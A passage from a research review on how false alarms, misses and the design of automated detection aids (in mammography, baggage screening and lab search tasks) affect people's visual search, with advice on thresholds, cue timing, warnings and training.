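| Response time on failures with an alarm | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any alarm or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

Dixon and colleagues print the first two tracking errors in the opposite order, but their conclusion that the perfect aid helped makes sense only with the order used here.

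False alarms hurt performance on the gauge task more than misses did. People accepted 35% of the false alarms as real failures, while people with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed. False alarms, but not misses, also delayed responses to correct alarms, probably because people double-checked the gauge first.

People with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked much worse than people with the perfect aid, even though their aid never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. This suggests that they kept watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce both compliance with alarms and reliance on the aid's silence.

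Another possible explanation is that people read the gauge in advance to prepare. It would have made sense to do so, because the aid went off on 72 of the 80 trials and only 56% of those alarms were correct, so people could expect to have to judge the gauge within seconds. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because preparation should have made responses faster, but people may have prepared and then double-checked.

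Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar asymmetry in a task closer to visual search. Sixty students had two seconds to look for a 3 among nine blurred digits. On aided trials, a red cue meant "threat" and a green one "no threat". In two groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time. The group whose red cue was right 95% of the time used the green cue to decide there was no 3, but the group whose red cue was right 75% of the time showed no sign of using it. In the other two groups, changing how often the green cue was right had no measurable effect on how people used the red one.

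To explain this result, Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm, so any kind of error makes them unwilling to trust an all-clear. Another proposed reason, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, doesn't readily explain the result, because both kinds of cue were visible and people learned after every trial whether they had been right. The result may not apply fully to aids that signal an all-clear by leaving the display unmarked, because a green cue is more noticeable than no mark.

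### When more false alarms helped

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) also found that false alarms harmed the task the aid supported more than misses did. The researchers tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated unmanned aircraft, searched the ground for targets and watched for system failures. When the pilots were busy inspecting a target, they took 4 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm from a miss-prone aid and 16 seconds after one from a false-alarm-prone aid. They detected 92% of failures without an aid, 58% with the miss-prone aid and 42% with the false-alarm-prone one.

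The miss-prone aid had a different drawback. In quieter periods, pilots using it spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots without an aid. They also tended to find fewer targets on the ground, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Each pilot experienced only 10 system failures, so the detection rates are imprecise.

*No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* also found a disadvantage for aids prone to false alarms in a simulated baggage search. People reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, whether the scoring encouraged them to be cautious or to say "present" readily.

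However, Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found that an alarm with more false alarms and fewer misses could help. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching a traffic display for conflicts, meaning aircraft that would come too close. A simple on-off alarm made 10 false alarms and 10 misses per block in the first experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the second, which used different pilots. Pilots' sensitivity to conflicts (d′) was higher in the second experiment (3.38 versus 1.89), and their tracking error was lower (245 versus 274).

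The second alarm was slightly more accurate, but Wickens and Colcombe doubt that this explains such a large improvement. They suggest that false alarms made pilots wait longer before responding, which made the judgement easier because the aircraft had moved closer. Waiting would not have this advantage in a still image, so the result is weak support for a low threshold in visual search. At most, it shows that extra false alarms are not always harmful when about 70% of alarms are correct. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefit for rare events, where the share of correct alarms can fall well below half.

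### Why most alarms are false when targets are rare

Suppose the aid with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate checks 10,000 displays, and 1% of them contain a target. It catches 90 of the 100 targets and raises false alarms on 990 of the other 9,900 displays. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are correct, or about 8%. In general, the share of correct alarms is

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where p is the prevalence, H is the aid's hit rate and F is its false alarm rate. The next table applies the formula to the same aid at different levels of prevalence.

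| Prevalence | Correct alarms | Silent displays that contain a target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 in 82 |
| 1% | 8% | 1 in 892 |
| 0.4% | 3.5% | 1 in 2,242 |

The lowest figure is roughly the prevalence that Wolfe assumes for breast screening in North America, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

At 1% prevalence, people see 11 false alarms for every correct one. They may come to ignore alarms (the "cry wolf" effect), even though a target is about eight times as likely after an alarm as before it. When the aid gives no alarm, there is no target 99.9% of the time, so experience gives people little reason to doubt the aid, although it still misses one target in ten. A designer could make half of the alarms correct by raising the threshold, but this detector would then miss about half of the targets.

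*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports signs of both problems in an experiment with 100 airport screeners. Electronic devices in 4.2% of the images contained bombs. The aid detected 75% of the bombs and had a false alarm rate of 9%, so about 27% of its alarms were correct. It helped screeners find bombs when the devices lay separately in trays. When the devices were inside packed bags, screeners ignored many alarms and missed most of the bombs that the aid had not marked.

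The researchers attribute those misses to over-reliance. But screeners without an aid saw only devices in trays, so the experiment can't show how many of the unmarked bombs in packed bags they would have found. Some of those bombs may have been very hard to see.

The results of Dixon's experiment might also change if failures were rare. The two imperfect aids were equally accurate only because half of the trials had a failure. If only 1% of trials did, the miss-prone aid would be right on about 99% of trials and the false-alarm-prone aid on 21%, with only about 1% of its alarms correct. People would probably respond even more slowly to those alarms. But the miss-prone aid would miss a failure on only one trial in 125, and people might stop watching closely enough to catch it. A designer therefore can't use a laboratory comparison at 50% prevalence to determine which aid would be safer where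 targets are rare.

### Where to set the threshold

Designers of security equipment usually set a low threshold for raising an alarm because a missed bomb can do so much harm. Huegli and colleagues report hit rates of 75% to 90% and false alarm rates of 6% to 20% for modern equipment that detects explosives in cabin baggage. Their 2025 experiment tested whether false marks from such a system would make screeners miss other dangerous objects.

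The final sample of 99 professional screeners searched images of bags for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated aid marked 48 of the 64 bombs and made 32 false marks. The first group saw false marks only on bags with nothing dangerous in them, the second only on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and the third on both. The second and third groups found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than the first. The results for guns were less clear, and all groups found at least 90% of the bombs.

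In the group that saw only miscues, half of the knife images had a miscue. If those images account for the whole difference, a miscue lowered the hit rate for knives by about 16 percentage points. But the group that saw both kinds of false mark had half as many miscues and did no better. Chance differences in skill between the groups may have contributed. Huegli and colleagues instead suggest that people who saw only miscues learned that a wrong mark meant the bag contained something else.

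The threshold can be lower if the person searching the image doesn't have to decide whether each alarm is correct. In both papers, Huegli's group recommends sending every marked bag for a further check, such as a test for traces of explosive. Screeners would still have to search the image for guns, knives and unmarked bombs. But at a false alarm rate of 6% to 20%, the airport would have to check 60 to 200 of every thousand harmless bags.

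Mammography gives a stronger reason to avoid misses. Taib and colleagues found that readers' hit rate fell sharply on cancers the software had not marked, while false marks did not increase false alarms. According to AuntMinnie, they advise companies to prioritize reducing missed cancers without increasing the number of marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Part of this difference may be because cases with many marks are harder to read.

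Companies can follow both parts of this advice only by improving the detector. With the same detector, a lower threshold catches more cancers only by marking more places.

An invented example shows how the trade-off might work. It applies the three thresholds from the beginning of this section to 10,000 displays, 100 of which contain a target. It assumes that people find 90% of the targets the aid marks and 40% of those it doesn't. The 40% figure is close to the median hit rate of Taib's readers on cancers the software missed.

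| | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets the aid marks | 73 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Displays with a false alarm | about 250 | 990 | about 2,700 |
| Correct alarms | 23% | 8% | 3.5% |
| Targets people find | 76 | 85 | 89 |

Moving from the middle to the low threshold yields about 4 more targets and roughly 1,700 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes two seconds to check, checking them adds nearly an hour of work, or about 15 minutes per additional target, which would be worthwhile if the targets were cancers or bombs.

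The gain depends on people continuing to take the alarms seriously. If the extra false alarms reduced the share of marked targets that people found from 90% to 86%, the gain would disappear. The high threshold would match the middle one only if people found about 72% of unmarked targets instead of 40%. A designer therefore needs to measure how people respond at each threshold, because the aid's error rates alone aren't enough to choose one.

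### Thresholds for crowded displays

None of these experiments varied the threshold and the number of distractors together, so the conclusions below about crowded displays are inferences. More distractors give the aid more chances to mark something harmless. If it wrongly marks each distractor 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one false mark will appear in about 10% of displays with 10 distractors and about 26% of displays with 30.

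A designer could raise the aid's threshold on crowded displays to keep the false alarm rate at 10%. But under the usual signal detection assumptions, an aid that caught 90% of targets among 10 distractors would then catch only about 81% among 30. It would leave more targets unmarked on the displays where people have the most trouble finding them without help.

The time needed to check the aid is a reason to accept more false marks in exchange for fewer misses. Inspecting a marked item takes the same time on any display, but when the aid marks nothing, confirming that no target is present takes longer the more items there are. On a crowded display, a false mark therefore wastes a smaller share of the search time, and a correct mark saves more time.

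This advantage shrinks as the number of marks grows. In the imaginary search, the searcher has 2 seconds and needs 0.1 seconds to check each item. If 6 of the 30 items are marked, checking those first leaves her time for only 14 of the other 24. She may also stop once she has rejected the marked items, as many people in Moher's experiment seem to have done after rejecting a single circle.

The most reasonable starting point for a crowded display is therefore a fairly low threshold with a limit on the number of marks, so that the aid shows only the most suspicious items. Designers would still have to test this at a realistic target prevalence. In the 2022 screening experiment, people searching packed bags ignored many of the aid's alarms, and a lower threshold would have helped only if they had acted on the additional ones.

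## Which displays, instructions and training reduce the harm?

Wrong cues do less harm when people search the display before they see the cue, but correct cues then help less too. A strong warning about the aid's mistakes may also reduce the harm, although when targets were fairly rare, a warning reduced false alarms but not misses. Graded marks, uncertainty ratings and heatmaps look promising, but the evidence for them is weaker. None of the experiments varied the number of items, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to crowded displays.

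### Showing the cue after a first search

A cue that appears only after a first search cannot draw attention away from the rest of the display during that search. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar tested such a cue with 20 people who had no medical training. In each session, they searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The cues were red boxes which, as in her group's earlier experiments, were right for 60% of cancers, wrong for 20% and missing for 20%. In one session, any box appeared with the image. In the other, people first answered without it, then saw the image again with any box added and could change their answer.

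People missed 21% of the cancers with the late box and 29% with the simultaneous one. The improvement came mainly from images with a wrong box. When the box was right, showing it late raised misses from 6% to 11%. Misses on images without a box and false alarms did not change significantly.

The overall miss rates of 21% with the late box and 29% with the simultaneous box apparently give equal weight to images with right, wrong and missing boxes. If they were weighted by how often each kind of image occurred, people using the simultaneous box would have had to miss over 60% of the cancers it didn't mark, which is implausible for this task. Right boxes were three times as common as wrong ones, and weighting by frequency lowers the miss rates to about 17% and 20%. The late box therefore prevented about 3 misses per 100 cancers rather than 8. On these figures, a simultaneous box would be better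 for an aid that marked more than about three quarters of the cancers correctly, because a late box would cause more misses among those cancers than it prevented among the others.

It is also unclear why people missed fewer cancers when a wrong box appeared late. They may have found the cancer in their first search and kept their answer. Or they may have missed it, believed the wrong box and switched to "present", which counted as a hit because there was a cancer elsewhere in the image. Kunar thinks the second explanation is likely, because people took 1.25 seconds over their first answer but only 0.52 seconds over their second, which is too short for another proper search. However, if people had become more willing to believe wrong boxes, false alarms on normal images should also have risen, and they did not. An experiment in which people had to point to the cancer could distinguish the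 two explanations.

The second look took only half a second, but on a crowded display people lose more time by not having the cue immediately. In the toy-block search, an immediate cue saved about 4 seconds when there were 32 objects.

Late cues may still cause some early quitting. Kunar describes an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2019) in which people covered less of the image before the marks appeared than people did when there was no aid, perhaps because they treated the aid as a safety net.

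Letting people decide whether to see the cue worked less well. In Kunar's other experiment, people asked for it on only 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the box appeared automatically, though their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. Kunar discarded 14% of the data, mostly because people had answered in under a fifth of a second, so the participants may not have been trying very hard. Two studies she cites found advantages for aids that people consult when they want to. In one, by Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), people clicked on a location in the image to see the aid's assessment of it and earned points for good performance.

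Having professionals examine an image before they see the aid's recommendation is not enough to protect them from its errors. In Pesapane's experiment with six breast radiologists, showing a wrong recommendation after the radiologist's own first look, instead of before it, barely reduced its influence. However, those recommendations were categories, which are harder to check than marks on the image.

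*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, the reason was sometimes that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. Readers who review a case after seeing an AI's output therefore don't always search the image again.

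### Marking a place or announcing a target

An aid can circle a suspicious item or announce only that the display contains a target. An announcement can't draw people to the wrong item, but they have to search the whole display to check it.

*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared two aids in a simulated luggage search. One put a green circle around the possible target, and the other put a green border around the whole image. People relied on the circle more appropriately than on the border. They also performed better when the circle was more reliable, whereas the border's reliability made little difference. One likely reason is that a circle is easier to check, so people can benefit from an accurate one without accepting everything it marks.

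In *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability on Simulated Luggage*, Liechty (2019) had 60 people look for knives in bags shown for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. A location cue and advice to stop or pass the bag both improved sensitivity when they were right 90% of the time, but not when they were right 60% of the time. At 90%, the location cue helped more than the advice. It raised the accuracy people reached with enough viewing time, but did not help them reach it sooner. Liechty suggests that people may have used the cue to double-check a smaller area.

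These results favour marking a location, but they measure overall performance with the aid and don't show that a wrong circle does less harm than a wrong announcement. In Galster's second experiment, the gap in performance between right and wrong aids was larger for location cues.

A picture of the target may keep people from accepting a look-alike by giving them something to compare it with. In Warden's toy-block search, people with a picture of the target in view correctly reported that it was missing far more often than people with an arrow. Showing the picture next to the arrow might therefore help, but the study didn't test this combination because each person had only one kind of cue at a time. Adding the picture also wouldn't help someone who recognises that an item is wrong but then gives up searching.

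### Graded marks

An ordinary mark, such as a box, looks the same whether the aid was almost certain or barely over its threshold. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, write that experts typically reject such boxes. Their alternative, *soft highlighting*, makes each part of an image more or less conspicuous depending on how confident the software is that it contains a target. They found that people performed better with it than with boxes. Untrained people searching for clusters of coloured dots also told targets from distractors better when the colour of each outline showed how likely a target was.

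Grading gives people a reason to doubt weak marks, which could reduce blind following. It also puts a faint mark on many targets that would otherwise have none, which should help people find them. A *likelihood alarm* applies the same idea to a whole display, with several levels of warning instead of one.

With a single threshold, the aid from the discussion of thresholds had a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate. The table shows what it could gain from using all three thresholds to create four levels. It assumes 10,000 displays, 100 of which contain a target.

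| | Displays with a target | Displays without a target | Chance of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | 73 | about 250 | 23% |
| Weak warning | 17 | about 740 | 2.3% |
| Very weak warning | 7.5 | about 1,700 | 0.4% |
| No warning | 2.5 | about 7,200 | 0.03% |

With the single threshold, the first two rows look the same, and people learn that only 8% of alarms are correct. The last two rows also look the same, so people don't know which silent displays to search for longer. The levels provide this information without requiring a better detector.

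However, people may then dismiss the weaker warnings, including the 17 on displays with a target. They may also not use the levels at all. In the dot-judging experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people did no better when the aid showed how strong its evidence was than when it gave only an answer.

### Telling people when the aid is unsure

A mammography system presented in December 2026 works much like a likelihood alarm. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes how it sorts the AI's predictions into three zones: findings of cancer that the reader can rely on, findings of no cancer that she can rely on, and uncertain predictions, for which she should use her own judgement. The system is meant to stop readers from deferring to the AI when it is most likely to be wrong.

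The average hit rate was 61.7% for unaided reading, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones. Specificity did not differ significantly. The comparison with unaided reading implies that people used the system, though Hall doesn't say how many. The experiment may have been small, since the hit rates would fit readers finding 37, 44 and 57 cancers in 60 readings of cancer cases. About a third of the cases that unaided readers cleared were cancer, so the test set must have had a much higher proportion of cancers than real screening does. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that larger reader studies are needed.

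Hall gives no separate results for wrong predictions, but the overall figures suggest where the improvement came from. Suppose that readers who relied on themselves in the uncertain zone missed 38% of the cancers there, as they did when unaided. Their overall miss rate of 5% would then mean that at most 13% of all cancers were in that zone, even if they found every cancer elsewhere. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from following the AI when it was confident and right. This benefit shows little about how readers cope when the AI is confident and wrong.

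Another approach uses the AI's uncertainty to decide whether radiologists read the image. HealthDay (2025) describes a Dutch method in which the AI decides alone whether to recall a woman when it is confident, and two radiologists read the mammogram when it is not. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), researchers applied this rule to more than 40,000 past examinations and found that it would have reduced the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the recall or cancer detection rates. Under this method, no radiologist checks the mammogram when the AI is confident but wrong. The study doesn't test over-reliance, because no radiologist read with the system.

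### Marking every item

An aid can also help people search even if it doesn't predict where the target is. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, had students look for a T among Ls in displays of 24 letters on a noisy background. Some letters were so faint that they were easy to overlook. On some trials, each letter had a yellow square around it. The squares gave no information about which letter was the T, so they could not direct people to the wrong one.

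In two experiments, people missed fewer of the faintest Ts when the squares were present, while misses of clearer Ts did not change reliably. The squares had no significant effect on search time in the first experiment, where they appeared on half of the trials. In the second, where they appeared on a quarter of the trials, people took longer to find the clearer Ts but not the faintest ones. In an earlier online experiment by the same researchers, the squares slowed search more generally. The online participants missed more Ts and gave up sooner when there was none, so they may have put in less effort.

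Eye tracking showed that people who missed a faint T without the squares had usually not looked close to it, while those who missed it with the squares had usually looked at it without recognising it. Most of the misses that the squares prevented were ones people would have repeated if they saw the same display again. This suggests that the squares helped some people find letters they would not have noticed however often they searched.

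In the online study, Li and colleagues also tried a yellow dot that appeared at random positions and a window that moved across the display in a spiral. Neither improved performance, so highlighting does not help merely by spreading attention across the display.

Marking every item addresses a different problem from the one studied in most of the wrong-cue experiments. In Moher's experiment, people stopped searching before they found a T that was equally visible in all conditions, and squares would not necessarily have made them continue. Unlike a correct cue, squares around every item also don't let people skip any. They suit displays where some items are hard to see and software can reliably find all the candidates. If the software misses an item, people may be even more likely to overlook it than they would be without the squares.

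### Warnings

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the aid makes mistakes. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson tested such warnings in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training. On images with a target, the red boxes were as reliable as in Kunar's other work.

In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers. The other half read that using the boxes incorrectly was likely to make them miss a cancer. This mild difference in wording had no measurable effect. Both groups missed the most targets when the box was in the wrong place.

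The second experiment used much stronger instructions. One group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were, and was told to use them. The other read that the boxes were often incorrect, and was told to "IGNORE the CAD cues". Half of the images contained a cancer. When the box was wrong, the warned group missed fewer cancers, made fewer false alarms and had a higher d′. The two groups missed about the same number of cancers when the box was right.

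There is fairly strong evidence that the instructions improved discrimination (d′) after wrong boxes, but much weaker evidence that they reduced misses. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the d′ results were 36 times as likely if the instructions had an effect as if they had none, while the results for misses were only about twice as likely.

In the third experiment, only 10% of the images contained a cancer. The strong warning again reduced false alarms on normal images that had a box, but it did not significantly reduce misses. This limits its value for real screening, where targets are much rarer and misses are usually more serious than false alarms.

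The change in prevalence also changed how accurate the warning was. Based on the trial counts, 57% of the boxes in the second experiment marked a cancer, compared with 20% in the third. Participants who became more sceptical of boxes in the third experiment were therefore right to do so, but this would not help them find cancers outside the boxes.

The warning does not seem to have made people search longer, and the average response times give no evidence that it prevents early quitting. In the second experiment, warned people answered in 1.60 seconds on average, compared with 1.74 seconds for people who had read the encouraging message. These averages include images of every kind, so the warned group might still have searched longer when the box was wrong.

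Kunar and Watson had no group with neutral instructions, so the difference between the groups may come partly from encouragement increasing reliance on the boxes, rather than from a warning reducing it. They also had no group without an aid, so we can't tell how much harm remained compared with unaided search. Wrong boxes still increased errors in every experiment, even among people told to ignore them.

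The people told to ignore the boxes clearly did not, because correct boxes still helped them. If they had obeyed, they would have lost that benefit. A designer who wants people to use an aid sensibly should therefore not copy the instruction literally. A better instruction might tell people to check the marked item and then search the rest as if there were no mark, which is the most accurate strategy for a search like Moher's.

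Warnings may help even less when the advice is hard to check. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice despite hearing that the system was unreliable.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's answer. It might help a reader notice that the software responded to something irrelevant, or it might make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

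The study by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, supports the more hopeful view. The six radiologists read the mammograms alone, then with AI recommendations, and finally with both recommendations and heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope reports how often they followed the recommendations that the researchers had made wrong:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
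|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong recommendation that came first | 65 of 180 cases (36%) | 32 of 180 (18%) |
| Changed a correct answer after a wrong recommendation | 61 of 180 (34%) | 31 of 180 (17%) |

The least experienced readers improved most. When the wrong recommendation came first, they followed it in 42% of cases without heatmaps and 20% with them. Accuracy showed no sign of falling on the recommendations that the researchers had not altered. It was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided.

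The effect is probably smaller in practice. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, and this repetition could have made them more confident in their own answers, even with at least a month between sessions. The adjusted analysis also gives a smaller effect than the raw counts. Its odds ratio of 0.56 corresponds to a fall in the rate of following wrong advice from 36% to about 24%, rather than to 18%.

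How the researchers created the errors matters even more. They shifted the software's recommendation by one category, but the heatmap presumably still showed what had led to the original recommendation, so a reader could have noticed the mismatch. When software makes its own mistake, the heatmap and the wrong recommendation come from the same faulty analysis, so they may not conflict.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* also found a benefit from showing more about how software reached its answer. Its four radiologists judged cropped images of suspicious lesions, so they did not have to search. Neither study shows whether a heatmap would help people find a target that the software had missed. A heatmap with no bright spot at the target might make them less likely to look there.

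### Practice with failures

People can also learn from experience that an aid fails. In the best-known test, which used a task other than visual search, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

In visual search, it matters which failures people practise with. Moher's participants apparently rejected most wrong circles without training, so more practice at spotting wrong marks might not help them much. They needed to learn that a target could be elsewhere. Training should therefore include displays where the aid misses the target, either by marking nothing or by marking something else. It should also show people the targets they missed. If people search more after learning of a miss, as in Chun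 and Wolfe's model, this feedback should make them less likely to quit early. But if the aid fails much more often in training than at work, people may learn to use it too little.

Working with an aid can be useful practice. After Goh took the aids away, people who had used one searched luggage better than people who had never had one. The advantage was greatest for those who had used the more reliable circle, and people who had used a circle had spent more time looking at the target. The participants were still learning the task, so the result doesn't show that an aid preserves experts' skills.

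Radiologists have proposed similar training, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists need to understand how a model fails in their local population and how it affects their perception. Conti and colleagues note that direct evidence on several cognitive biases in breast imaging is still limited.

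### Checking the aid locally

People can't adjust to an aid's errors if nobody knows how often it makes them. A local audit could measure this, but auditing routine cases takes a long time when targets are rare. Suppose software normally misses 15% of cancers and a faulty update raises this to 25%. A clinic would need about 110 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, it would have to screen roughly 19,000 women to reach that number.

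A quicker method is to run each new version on a stored set of images with known targets before anyone uses it. The set should include cancers that doctors found between screenings, because a set made up only of cancers found with the software's help would overstate its accuracy. An audit can't show how people respond to the aid. To measure this, a supervisor could occasionally insert images with known targets that the aid has not marked, and compare how often people find them with and without the aid.

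### Advice for displays with many items

Delaying the cue becomes less practical as items are added, because people have to complete a longer search before they get any help. If they have only two or three seconds, they may never finish that search, and an immediate cue makes more sense. The delay is easier to justify when people have plenty of time and a miss would be serious, especially if the aid often misses targets.

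Marking a location is more useful on a crowded display. Telling people to keep searching after they reject a mark also matters more, because more of the display is still unexamined. But following that instruction takes more effort on every display without a target, so people may follow it less consistently.

| Advice | Tested | Inferred for crowded displays |
|---|---|---|
| When there is time, have people search and answer before they see the cue | Yes, with novices and mammograms | The time cost grows with the number of items |
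| Mark a place instead of only announcing a target | Yes, in luggage images, for overall performance | The advantage grows with the number of items |
| Keep a picture of the target next to the cue | Each cue only by itself | It helps when many distractors look like the target |
| Show how confident the aid is | Yes, for overall performance | It helps people choose among many marks |
| Outline every item when some are faint | Yes, among 24 letters | It works with more items if software can find them all |
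| Tell people to search the rest after rejecting a mark | No, only general warnings | It reduces early quitting |
| Practise with unmarked targets and give feedback on misses | No, only failures in a different task | It reduces early quitting |
| Test each new version of the aid on known targets | No | The test set needs crowded displays as well as sparse ones |
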